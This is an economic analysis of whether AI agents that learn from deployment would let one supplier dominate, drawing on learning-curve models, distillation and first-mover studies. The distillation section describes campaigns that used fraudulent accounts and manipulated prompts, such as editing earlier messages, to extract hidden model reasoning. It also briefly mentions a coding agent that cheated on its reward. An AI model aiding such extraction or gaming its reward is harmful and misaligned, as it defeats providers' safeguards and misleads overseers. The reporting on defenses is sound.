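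A supplier whose costs were a third lower than its rival's could still undercut it and make a good profit, so spillovers as large as those in memory chips would not keep the market open by themselves. Such spillovers would also discourage followers from selling below cost to gain experience, since the leader would pick up part of what they learned.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of θ for AI agents. It could be lower than in chips because sharing improvements within a firm has become much easier, while sharing between firms still depends on people, products and contracts. IBM's engineers, whom Irwin and Klenow quote, had to compare results between plants in Germany and Vermont in detail to spread an improvement from one to the other. An AI supplier can give all its agents an improvement by copying a file.

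### Research papers and departing staff

Methods for training AI have often spread through research papers. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but this did not give Google the lead in using it. OpenAI was the first to bet heavily on large language models, and Korinek and Vipra write that both of Google's AI divisions were "caught by surprise" by their rapid rise.

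Some companies still publish how their models learn. Google has described Nested Learning, and Cursor has explained how it turns users' reactions into scores for its coding agent, including how the agent cheated. Another coding company could follow the same procedure and avoid the same mistakes. It would still need its own users, because Cursor did not publish the billions of tokens from user sessions.

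Employees who move to a rival take knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which promising experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later its models were close to OpenAI's in capability. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, and within 17 months it had a model among the top three on a popular ranking, according to Korinek and Vipra. Neither company started with OpenAI's users or their conversations, but both had a great deal of money. Korinek and Vipra conclude from xAI's rise that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leading labs.

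That evidence comes from models that learned little from their users. If agents start learning on the job, a departing engineer could still take the method to a new employer, but not the leader's records. The engineer would be most useful to another large lab, which has its own records to apply the method to. Staff moves would help the second and third suppliers keep up with the first, but would help a start-up much less.

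### Distillation

Distillation copies skills directly by training one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). AI labs often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. Distillation becomes a spillover when the teacher belongs to someone else.

Even a small amount of a model's output can be useful for training a rival. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen. In a February 2026 project, researchers had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train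 a smaller model to organize such teams. So distillation can pass on some of the skills agents need for long jobs.

American labs say that commercial copying is much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named those labs and three others in a joint warning about large-scale distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it made their development much faster and cheaper.

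Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. A US official told reporters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because American labs and officials want to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

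Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the rare skills it misses matter for learning on the job. If the 16 million exchanges with Claude had been a random sample of real jobs, a problem that comes up in one job out of a million would have appeared about 16 times, and the copier wouldn't have known that those exchanges were special. A follower with customers could do better by sending the leading model only the jobs its own agent had failed. It would then need far fewer exchanges, so distilling rare skills should also work best for suppliers that already handle many jobs.

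A follower that knows what to ask may need only a few good demonstrations to learn a skill. The leader's agent may have needed hundreds of attempts to master a problem, but the follower's agent can start from the solution. This is a weakness in the flywheel, because experience lets the leader's agents produce the solutions that a follower would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

A student model learns more when its teacher explains more. The model in *AhaBench*, for example, learned far more from explanations than from answers alone. Modern language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can serve as the explanation. Labs therefore hide most of it and show users a summary.

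Copiers then tried to extract the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes one campaign that began in early July. Its operators manipulated their interactions with the models to make them reproduce the protected reasoning, without breaking into OpenAI's systems. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI later tested whether the reasoning was worth protecting. Student models trained on the full reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries.

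Defenses have improved quickly. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's software now checks for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. It also drops the stored reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, because such edits had been a way to get the model to reveal it.

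Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new safeguards reduced distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. That figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the extraction it knows about, and distillers can still train on final answers. Even so, the safeguards were part of the reason the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

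### Open-weight models

An open-weight model gives a rival much more than distillation does, because anyone can download its parameters and continue training them. Memory chips are a partial precedent. Irwin and Klenow write that Japan's state telephone company passed chip designs and production technology to other Japanese firms at little cost in the 1970s and early 1980s. One historian of the industry doubted that those firms could have caught up so quickly without this help.

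Korinek and Vipra's figures give a measure of how far open models trailed in late 2024. The ranking they used compares models by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. If one model scores D points more than another, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In a ranking based on preferences about short answers, OpenAI's best model scored 1,340, Meta's open Llama 3.1 scored 1,267, and the original GPT-4 from March 2023 scored 1,186. At those scores, Llama would beat the original GPT-4 about 61 percent of the time and lose to OpenAI's best model about 60 percent of the time. The original GPT-4 had been the leading model, and less than 20 months later anyone could download a better one. The ranking is weak evidence of skill at long jobs, however.

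Companies that are behind have a reason to give their models away. Meta was late to language models, and Korinek and Vipra argue that offering Llama for free was its only way to matter in the market. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving Llama away.

Learning on the job would make this strategy less attractive. People who download a model can run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see their work. For example, Cursor built Composer from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, and Cursor rather than Moonshot collected the experience from Composer's users. An open-weight developer whose models spread widely this way might gain very little deployment experience, and would have to get skills from research, its own paying customers or distillation. If the leading labs block distillation, open models could fall further behind even if their developers keep releasing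 them.

Companies that build on open models, as Cursor did, could still become the specialized competitors that Sutskever expects.

### Customers that keep their own records

A supplier can't easily stop its customers from keeping records of their own business. The furniture maker has its invoices, its accounting entries and usually the messages in which employees corrected the agent. A new supplier's agent could practice on last year's invoices, compare its results with what the accountants finally approved, and learn about the finance director before it starts work.

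A new agent learns most from records that show why people made each decision. It would learn much less from a list of approved invoices. The old agent could explain its decisions, but its explanations are also less useful when its reasoning is hidden. OpenAI's result with full reasoning and summaries suggests that a customer with only summaries would also retrain a new agent less well. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

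Contracts may also limit how much experience reaches rivals. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic doesn't allow customers to train competing systems without permission. A company moving its notes to another supplier is very different from a lab with thousands of false accounts. But if the company trained a rival supplier's agent on two years of its old agent's work, it and its old supplier could disagree about whether it was recovering its own knowledge or copying the supplier's.

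When a customer moves its records to a rival, the leader loses most of the advantage it gained from learning about that customer. If many customers moved their records to the same rival, the leader could also lose some of its advantage from pooled learning, because each customer's records would include examples of how the leader's agent handles common problems. The rival would first have to win those customers or pay them for copies of their records.

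### Secrecy and chip limits

A company can protect a model from copying most completely by keeping it internal, because outsiders can't distill a model they can't use. But a model that never works for customers doesn't learn from them, so a supplier that relies on deployment experience has to expose its agents to copying to improve them. A lab that improves its models mainly through automated research doesn't face this conflict.

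A lab could limit this leakage by collecting records from the agents it sells, training a stronger model on them for its own use, and distilling that model into a smaller version for customers. Rivals would then have only the smaller version to copy. The lab would give up some revenue, and it would risk a competitor selling a better agent while it held the stronger model back.

Limits on computing power, by contrast, can prevent a follower from doing what the leader did even when it knows what that was. On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that uses license requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centers abroad. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule could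 also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until 2027.

A chip shortage would do more damage if agents learned on the job. A supplier needs chips both to train a model and to run it for customers, so with fewer chips it would serve fewer customers and gain less experience. The shortage also makes distillation more valuable. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal of distillation was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly, AsiaOne reported. Blocking both distillation and access to chips should therefore hurt followers more than blocking either alone. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both restrictions tightening in November.

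In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If so, followers can use better methods to make up for some of the computing power they lack.

These limits apply to Chinese companies, so they are a poor reason to expect a single winner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all buy advanced chips, hire each other's researchers and collect records from many customers. Closing the channels to China would remove several of the companies most likely to push prices down, but the American labs would still compete with each other.

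### A rival with last year's model

Suppose the leader's agents learn on the job, and a rival gets a copy of the leader's model from a year ago but none of the work records. The rival gains every shared skill the model had then, including how to handle rare problems. It can also read all of the model's reasoning and use the model to train its own, without anyone blocking its account. Because it didn't pay for any of the learning, it can charge less.

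A rival's year-old copy lacks whatever the leader's agents learned in the past year. How much that matters depends on how fast the leader's experience is growing. If the leader does the same amount of work every year and nothing goes out of date, then at the end of its second year it has twice the experience in the rival's copy, and on the aircraft learning curve the rival's costs are 25 percent higher than the leader's. At the end of the leader's tenth year, the past year's work makes up only a tenth of its experience, and the rival's costs are about 3 percent higher.

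The delay puts a rival at a much larger cost disadvantage while the market is growing quickly. If the leader's experience doubles every year, a rival's costs are about 12 percent higher than the leader's with a copy that is six months old, 25 percent higher with one that is a year old, and 56 percent higher with one that is two years old, however long the leader has been in business. Slowing the leaks is therefore most valuable to the leader in the early years, when customers are choosing their first agents.

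The missing records would matter more when the rival wanted to build its next model. It could have the old model generate training examples, but it wouldn't know which rare problems to include and couldn't easily check whether the new model could still solve them. The leader could test each new version on thousands of unusual jobs from its records, while the rival might discover a lost skill only when a customer complained.

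Finally, the rival would know nothing about the leader's individual customers, and it would have no steady supply of new work. Customers who had kept their records could give them to the rival. The lack of new work is harder to fix, because the copied model would start to go out of date as soon as the rival received it. To stay close, the rival would need either another copy every year or enough customers for its agents to learn what the leader's were learning.

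## When a lead sustains itself in economic models

A supplier with better agents wins more work, but whether its lead widens also depends on how rivals and customers respond. A weaker supplier can sell below cost to gain experience. The leader can cut prices to prevent this, and customers can give the weaker supplier some work to keep a choice of suppliers. Economists have modeled this contest since the early 1980s, usually for manufacturing. In 2026 an economist at RAND built a related model of advanced AI, the most explicit test so far of the sixth premise.

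### An established supplier and a newcomer

*The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) works through numerical examples of competition between firms with learning curves. Its best-known lesson is that learning keeps newcomers out most effectively when its speed is moderate.

Suppose experience lowers the cost of a task in a straight line from $10 to $4, and an established supplier has already done 1 million tasks. A newcomer trying to match that supplier's current cost can charge no more than that cost until it catches up.

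| Tasks needed to get from $10 to $4 | Established supplier's cost now | Newcomer's total loss while catching up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4.00 | $3,000 |
| 1 million | $4.00 | $3 million |
| 100 million | $9.94 | $30,000 |

An established supplier has little lasting advantage if learning is fast, because newcomers soon catch up, and little advantage at first if learning is slow, because it hasn't learned much yet. But slow learning stops helping newcomers once the established supplier has had time to finish it. After 100 million tasks, catching up on the slowest of these curves would cost $300 million. AI agents take longest to learn to handle rare problems, so a leader's experience with those could be more expensive for newcomers to match.

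Learning also changes how a supplier should set its prices. *学習効果と動態的市場競争*, a Japanese article by 李 on learning and competition, describes Spence's solution for a monopolist that knows its future costs and demand and values future profits as much as present ones. Such a firm should base its price on the cost it will have at the end of its planning period. A supplier whose cost per task will fall from $10 to $4 would therefore set prices from the first day as if each task already cost $4. Very low early prices can be a sensible investment in learning, which makes them hard to distinguish from an attempt to ruin a competitor.

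*Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1988) finds that this kind of competition is most likely to end in monopoly when learning is strong and the knowledge stays inside the firm that did the work. A firm with slightly lower costs can then underprice its rival, make every sale, and become the only one still learning.

In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's 1985 version, a rival can enter the market at any time by paying a small cost that it can't recover. In one of the central examples, the threat of entry has no effect on the established firm, which doesn't have to lower its prices. This is probably because a newcomer expects a price war as soon as it arrives, so it would never earn back even a small entry cost.

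That is a full winner-take-all market, but it depends on customers switching to whoever is cheapest and on rivals learning little from the leader's work. If a rival learned as much from that work as memory-chip makers learned from each other, it would keep learning even if it made no sales.

Learning doesn't always lead to monopoly, even when it is private. *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry* (Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy, 1996) models many firms that each take the market price as given. If a firm's costs rise more and more steeply as it produces more at once, no single firm can serve everybody cheaply, so many survive. But no firm can profitably enter after the industry starts, because it would lack the early firms' experience.

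AI suppliers would be in a similar position if each had to pay more and more for extra chips. Several could then share the market while remaining safe from newcomers. That outcome is much closer to the profitable oligopoly Amodei described than to a monopoly.

### Two suppliers competing for each sale

Real customers don't all choose the cheapest supplier. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modeled two firms that sell somewhat different products to one buyer after another, without knowing exactly what each buyer prefers. Later versions of this model use a simple formula for the chance that the leader wins a sale:

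1 / (1 + e^(−g/σ))

Here g is how much less the leader charges, and σ measures how much buyers' tastes differ. If the leader is $1 cheaper and σ is $1, it wins 73 percent of sales. If σ is $5, it wins only 55 percent. The same price gap would therefore win the leader more sales if AI agents all did the same job in the same way than if different agents suited different companies.

Cabral and Riordan proved that if firms care either very little or a great deal about future profits, the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale, and its chance rises as its lead grows.

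When firms care only about current profit, the leader charges less because it passes on some of its cost advantage. When firms are patient, the leader charges less because it has more to lose from an equal contest than the follower has to gain. Two equal firms compete away most of their profits, while a firm far ahead can charge more without losing many customers, so the leader accepts a lower price now to keep the follower from catching up. For moderately patient firms, neither result is guaranteed. Cabral and Riordan constructed examples in which firms finish learning after two sales and the leader is not favored.

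Even where the leader's chance of winning keeps rising, its lead may be temporary. In this model, a firm stops learning after a certain number of sales, and the follower always has some chance of making the next one. If neither firm leaves the market, both eventually reach the lowest possible cost and the lead disappears. A monopoly can last only if the follower leaves before then. When Cabral and Riordan added running costs that a firm could avoid by closing, the leader gained a reason to charge very low prices to drive its rival out.

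For AI suppliers, this makes investors' patience very important. A lab that has fallen behind but can still raise money will keep winning some customers and learning from them. If its investors expect it to fail, they may stop funding it, and the leader then gets the market even though the lab could have caught up.

Forgetting can preserve a lead without driving anybody out. David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and two co-authors showed this in 2010, in a model that Deng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power*, describe and extend. Each firm has a level of know-how, e, between 1 and 30. A sale raises it by one level, but in every period the firm may also lose a level. If the rate of forgetting is 3 percent, the chance of a loss is

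1 − 0.97^e

so a firm with more know-how is more likely to lose some of it. Suppose cost starts at $10, falls by 20 percent with each doubling of know-how, and stops falling at level 15, where it is $4.18. A leader above that level wins 90 percent of sales. The follower is at level 5, where it gains a level in 10 percent of periods and loses one in 14 percent. It therefore slides back until gains and losses balance, between levels 3 and 4, and its cost stays at about $6.70.

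The leader loses know-how more often than the follower does, but it makes enough sales to replace it. Its cost advantage of about $2.50 lets it keep charging about $2.20 less than the follower, the price gap needed to win 90 percent of sales when σ is $1. Without forgetting, the follower would need only ten more sales to match the leader's cost. Lockheed's history suggests that forgetting hurts a supplier whose sales have collapsed, but it can do more harm to one whose sales never took off.

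Besanko and colleagues also found that models with forgetting often have several possible outcomes for the same costs and customers. In one, the firms compete hard for early sales because each expects the loser to stay behind. In another, both expect to keep sharing the market, so they price less aggressively. Knowing the learning curve exactly would not be enough to predict which outcome an industry will reach.

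### Customers who look ahead

In the models discussed so far, buyers think only about their current purchase. *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers* (Sweeting, Jia and colleagues, 2022) extends an earlier model, in which firms can enter and leave, to include buyers who realize that today's choice affects how many sellers they will have later. When buyers ignored the future, the earlier model could often end either with one seller taking over or with two surviving.

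Sweeting and colleagues gave each buyer a share of the benefit that all buyers will get from future purchases. The share ranges from zero, where buyers ignore the future, to 100 percent, where there is only one buyer, who bears the full cost of a future monopoly. For the main example in the earlier research, a share of 15 percent, as in a market with six or seven equally large customers, was enough to leave only one outcome, in which both sellers stay in business forever. Fairly small shares can have this effect because, in this model, a single sale may convince a struggling seller never to leave.

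These buyers don't necessarily pay less, because sellers have less reason to cut early prices when neither can drive the other out of the market. Keeping two sellers can therefore leave buyers worse off, even though buyers and sellers taken together gain.

Most customers for AI agents are far too small to benefit much from keeping a second supplier in business. A company that accounts for a thousandth of future spending would get about a thousandth of the benefit, so it has little reason to accept a worse agent. Governments and the large cloud companies that resell models are the most likely to do so. The 15 percent figure comes from one set of assumptions about costs and entry, so it isn't a general threshold.

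Large customers can add to the leader's advantage if they bargain hard without thinking about the future. Most models assume that sellers announce their prices, but Deng and colleagues let buyers negotiate. Suppose a task costs the leader $4 and the follower $6, and they would like to charge $5.80 and $7, which makes the leader $1.20 cheaper. If buyers negotiate both prices down close to cost, the gap grows to nearly $2, because the leader's profit margin was larger. With σ at $1, the leader's chance of winning a sale rises from 77 percent to as much as 88 percent.

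Harder bargaining by buyers also reduces what the leader will earn from each future sale, but Deng and colleagues found that a moderate amount of buyer bargaining power often strengthens the leader's incentive to stay ahead, provided that firms don't lose what they've learned too quickly. The leader expects its lead to last longer, so the value of winning the next sale rises for the leader relative to the follower. Discounts that big companies win from AI suppliers could therefore benefit those companies and still make the market more concentrated.

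### RAND's model of three gaps

These models are about firms whose costs fall with practice. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) instead considers two competing economies after AI becomes able to do any work people can do. Sytsma asks when an early lead would fade and when it would grow until the follower could no longer restore the balance.

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses it, and the hardware gap, h, is how much more computing infrastructure the leader has. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of zero means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

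The leader begins with a head start that lasts between three months and two years. After it has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change each year roughly as follows:

change in x = βz − ax

change in z = ρx − bz

change in h = μy − ch

β measures how much the technology gap gains from deployment, because AI systems improve by being used. ρ measures how much extra deployment better technology wins. μ measures how far a lead in income, y, turns into more hardware. The rates a, b and c are how quickly the gaps would close by themselves, as the follower copies the leader's technology, adopts AI and builds its own data centers. (Sytsma writes these rates as negative numbers.) If investment responds quickly, the income gap is simply the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If investors are slow, the income gap takes longer to appear, but in the case with enough hardware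 this doesn't change whether the lead grows.

The first two equations describe the deployment flywheel. When a is positive, so that rivals do catch up with the leader's technology over time, a lead keeps growing if

βρ > ab

If the deployment gap is held at 1, the technology gap eventually settles at β/a. A technology gap of that size would support a deployment gap of (β/a) × (ρ/b). If this is more than 1, the resulting deployment gap is larger than the original one, and both gaps grow. If it is less than 1, both shrink.

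If a and b are both 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lead grows if β and ρ are both 0.3, because their product is 0.09, and fades if both are 0.1, because their product is 0.01. If the follower's copying halved the technology gap every year, a would be about 0.7 and the threshold would rise to 0.14. If β and ρ were equal, each would then have to be above about 0.37 for the lead to grow.

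The same condition applies to the example in the argument's sixth premise, where a leader that has done 10 percent more work has agents that are 2 percent better. Each 1 percent of extra work makes the agents about 0.2 percent better, so the lead sustains itself only if each 1 percent improvement in quality wins at least 5 percent more work. If being 2 percent better wins 15 percent more work, the response is 7.5 percent per 1 percent of quality, and the lead sustains itself because 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, which is above 1. If it wins only 5 percent more work, the response is 2.5 and the product is 0.5, so the lead does not sustain itself.

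On the aircraft learning curve, a firm with 1 percent more experience has costs about 0.32 percent lower. As a rough benchmark, a supplier of AI agents that learned at the same rate would sustain its lead only if each 1 percent advantage in cost or quality brought it more than 3 percent more work. Businesses that compare agents carefully might respond that strongly, but the search users whom Allcott and colleagues studied responded far less strongly.

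A lead that passes the threshold can still grow slowly. If a and b are 0.2 and β and ρ are 0.3, the log gaps grow by about 10 percent a year. A leader that starts 5 percent ahead in both technology and deployment would have about twice the follower's income after 20 years. That is a large difference, but in that time a better method, a new kind of model or a government could change the conditions that the equations describe.

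### When hardware limits deployment

The condition for a lead to sustain itself changes when computing power runs short. In Sytsma's model, this happens when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. Deployment then falls to what the hardware allows, and technology improves only with that deployment. The leader has to widen its hardware gap before it can learn more from use.

It can do this by reinvesting its income. More hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the technology, and better technology brings in more money for hardware. With fast investment, this loop keeps a lead growing if

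βμ > a(c − μ)

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, limited hardware keeps a lead from growing. All three gaps close at a rate of 0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The product of β and ρ is 0.08, more than three times the flywheel's threshold of 0.0225, so the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful. But βμ is only 0.01, below the reinvestment loop's threshold of 0.015. Sytsma calls this case the "stable gap" because the leader stays ahead without pulling away. If μ rose to 0.07, reinvestment would be strong enough for the lead to grow.

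Sytsma varies μ from 0.003 to 0.1, which represents spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of an economy's output on AI infrastructure. The low end is based on worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and the high end on what a country might spend in wartime. At the low end, the reinvestment loop in this example would be far too weak to sustain a lead. Sustaining a lead would take spending of about 6.5 percent of output, which no country has come close to devoting to AI.

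An AI lab doesn't have to pay for chips out of its own income, because investors can fund a lab that is behind, as they did with Anthropic and xAI. A firm's reinvestment loop is therefore weaker than an economy's when investors readily fund labs that are behind, but stronger when they will fund only the leader.

### What the simulations can and cannot show

Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. Investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the other half. Sytsma marked runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year.

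| Result after 20 years | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| The system returns toward balance | 844 | 21% |
| The lead grows, but to less than 100-fold | 1,132 | 28% |
| 100-fold, with self-reinforcing research | 1,942 | 49% |
| 100-fold, through hardware reinvestment | 80 | 2% |
| 100-fold, through the deployment flywheel alone | 2 | 0.05% |

Research is self-reinforcing when better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap widens by itself. In the equations, *a* becomes negative. Self-reinforcing research was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and hardware reinvestment accounted for most of the other 4 percent. In the online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing research and 14.5 years without it.

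In this model, an early lead determines who benefits from a self-reinforcing loop but can't create the loop. A longer head start made the final gap bigger but hardly changed how often a lead grew. With fast investment, the lead reached 100-fold in 46 percent of runs after a three-month head start and in 62 percent after a two-year one, while the share of runs returning toward balance stayed between 20 and 22 percent.

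These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Sytsma treated every value within a range as equally likely, and the range for self-reinforcing research went from −0.30, where the technology gap closes fairly quickly, to +0.50, where it grows explosively. Any value above zero makes the lead grow, and five-eighths of the range is above zero, so the choice of range alone guaranteed that roughly 62 percent of the runs would diverge. If the range had ended at +0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been above zero.

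About 2,500 runs assumed self-reinforcing research, and 78 percent of them reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without that assumption, only 82, or about 5 percent, reached that gap. Sytsma found that using a 50-fold threshold, or giving capital a smaller role in the economy, would change the overall results by only about one percentage point, far less than the assumption about research does.

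Sytsma acknowledges that the range for β, from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, is not based on measurements. If the technology gap closes at 0.2 a year, the aircraft learning curve would correspond to a β of only about 0.06. In a typical run, learning is much stronger than economists have usually found in factories, though aircraft factories may be a poor guide to AI.

The ranges also leave out very fast copying. At −0.30, the technology gap takes a little over two years to halve, but Korinek and Vipra's figures suggest that leading models have sometimes lost their advantage sooner. The equations are also linear, so the follower never tries harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, some leads that grow forever in the model would level off at a very large but finite size.

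The flywheel worked alone in only two runs, but this isn't strong evidence against the argument about learning agents. Sytsma attributes the small number to the narrow conditions that a pure flywheel needs. The inequality itself is easy to satisfy with these ranges, since β times ρ exceeds the threshold in about 86 percent of draws without self-reinforcing research. The pure flywheel is rare because the hardware limit usually takes effect as deployment grows and turns the flywheel into the slower reinvestment loop.

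That limit is also stricter than it looks, because it compares the gaps between the two economies instead of the amounts each one has. If both have the same number of chips, and more than they can use, the hardware gap is zero. Any lead in deployment then counts as constrained, and the leader learns nothing extra from using its AI more widely. A model that measured each side's capacity might produce many more pure flywheels.

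Sytsma's competitors are whole economies, which is the biggest obstacle to applying these results to a market. A company can move its work from one AI supplier to another in a few weeks, but a country's businesses can't all move to another country. Engineers and ideas also pass between labs in the same city more easily than between rival nations. Both differences affect the closing rates, and ρ would probably be higher between firms. An economy could build an enormous lead while its own AI suppliers competed fiercely, so even a correct forecast of national dominance would provide little evidence about whether one firm would win.

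### When AI research would reinforce itself

Because self-reinforcing research accounts for most of the extreme results in Sytsma's model, it matters what a real lab would need to achieve it. A faster pace at one lab isn't enough to make its lead self-reinforcing. Its research also has to speed up more than its rivals' research does. Sytsma's upper limit of +0.50 comes from a calculation in which only the leader can automate its research. Software progress starts at 1.4 a year in logarithms, which means doubling about every six months, and automation makes it four times as fast. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress matters for the technology gap and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the extra speed:

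0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

If automation only doubled the leader's pace and no rival sped up, the same calculation would give 0.25 × 0.5 × (2 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.18. If rivals also doubled their pace, the leader would gain no speed relative to them, and the result would be zero.

Sytsma's use of this number also has a problem. A lab that always works four times as fast as its rival adds the same amount to the log gap every year. In the model, a positive value means the gap grows by more each year than it did the year before, so the leader's speed advantage has to keep growing too. That could happen if each better AI model sped up its developer's research further. Observing that one lab's pace had doubled wouldn't show this, because the doubling could be a single lasting increase in speed or the start of a continuing acceleration.

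If research reinforces itself, the firm that benefits might not be the one with the most deployed agents, because the lead would come mainly from research. The 1,942 runs that reached a 100-fold gap this way therefore do little to support the claim that learning on the job would make one firm unbeatable.

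## How long early leaders have stayed ahead, in past industries and in AI

Economic models can show how a lead might sustain itself, but not how often real leaders have stayed ahead. Business researchers have studied that since the 1980s, mostly under the name "first-mover advantage". Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010) defines it as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. In principle the benefit is extra profit, but many studies use market share or survival, which are easier to measure.

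### Pioneers, early leaders and experienced firms

Chux started selling disposable diapers in 1950. Procter & Gamble entered in 1961, and by 1990 it led the market with Pampers and Luvs. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) call a firm like Chux the pioneer because it was the first to sell in its category. The early leader is the firm with the largest share when the market begins to grow quickly, and it often enters years after the pioneer.

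The deployment flywheel depends on accumulated output rather than on being first. A pioneer has the most output at first, but if the market grows, its early sales soon become a small part of the total. In the earlier example of two AI suppliers, a follower with a quarter of the leader's experience nearly caught up once each had done another 12 million tasks. A pioneer's failure is therefore weak evidence against the flywheel. Early leaders are a better comparison because they sell the most while the market grows large.

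OpenAI has arguably led in both technology and sales. Korinek and Vipra write that it has led the field of large language models since it released GPT-1 in 2018, and its products also had the largest share of spending in 2023. Neither fact shows whether its agents have done more work than its competitors' agents, and the answer could differ between programming and accounting.

### What happened to pioneers

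Early research found that pioneers had an advantage. In 1985 William Robinson and Claes Fornell compared 371 consumer-goods businesses and found that pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, early followers 17 percent, and late entrants 12 percent.

Golder and Tellis saw two problems with the database behind these figures. It included only surviving businesses, and it relied on each business to say whether it had been "one of the pioneers" in its market. About 52 percent said they had been, including businesses that competed with each other in the same market.

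Golder and Tellis instead reconstructed the history of 50 product categories from books and periodicals. They preferred sources published when each market was new, because later memories tend to favor the winners. In 1965, for example, *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains." They could identify the pioneer and trace what happened to it in 36 of the categories.

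| | Pioneers in Robinson and Fornell's data | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis's data | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Share of firms that failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Share of firms that led the market in 1990 | Not reported | 11% | 53% |

Counting the failures changes the result a great deal. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed and so had no sales. The 19 survivors had an average share of 19 percent, which gives an average for all pioneers of

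(17 × 0 + 19 × 19) / 36 ≈ 10 percent

Including failures explains about half of the gap between this figure and the earlier estimates. Golder and Tellis think most of the rest comes from using historical records to identify the real pioneers.

Pioneers also lost the lead quickly. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years, and those years often came before the product sold in large numbers. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer overall, and five years after it in the postwar categories. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to their willingness to spend heavily on building the market.

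The results for early leaders give more support to the argument about learning agents, since more than half of those firms still led decades later. But their average market share was 28 percent, far from nearly all of the market. The sample is also tilted in their favor, because Golder and Tellis chose 19 of the 36 categories from lists of famous pioneers or long-lasting leaders, partly to give the case for pioneers its best chance. In the other 17 categories, fewer than half of the early leaders still led, and their average share was 21 percent.

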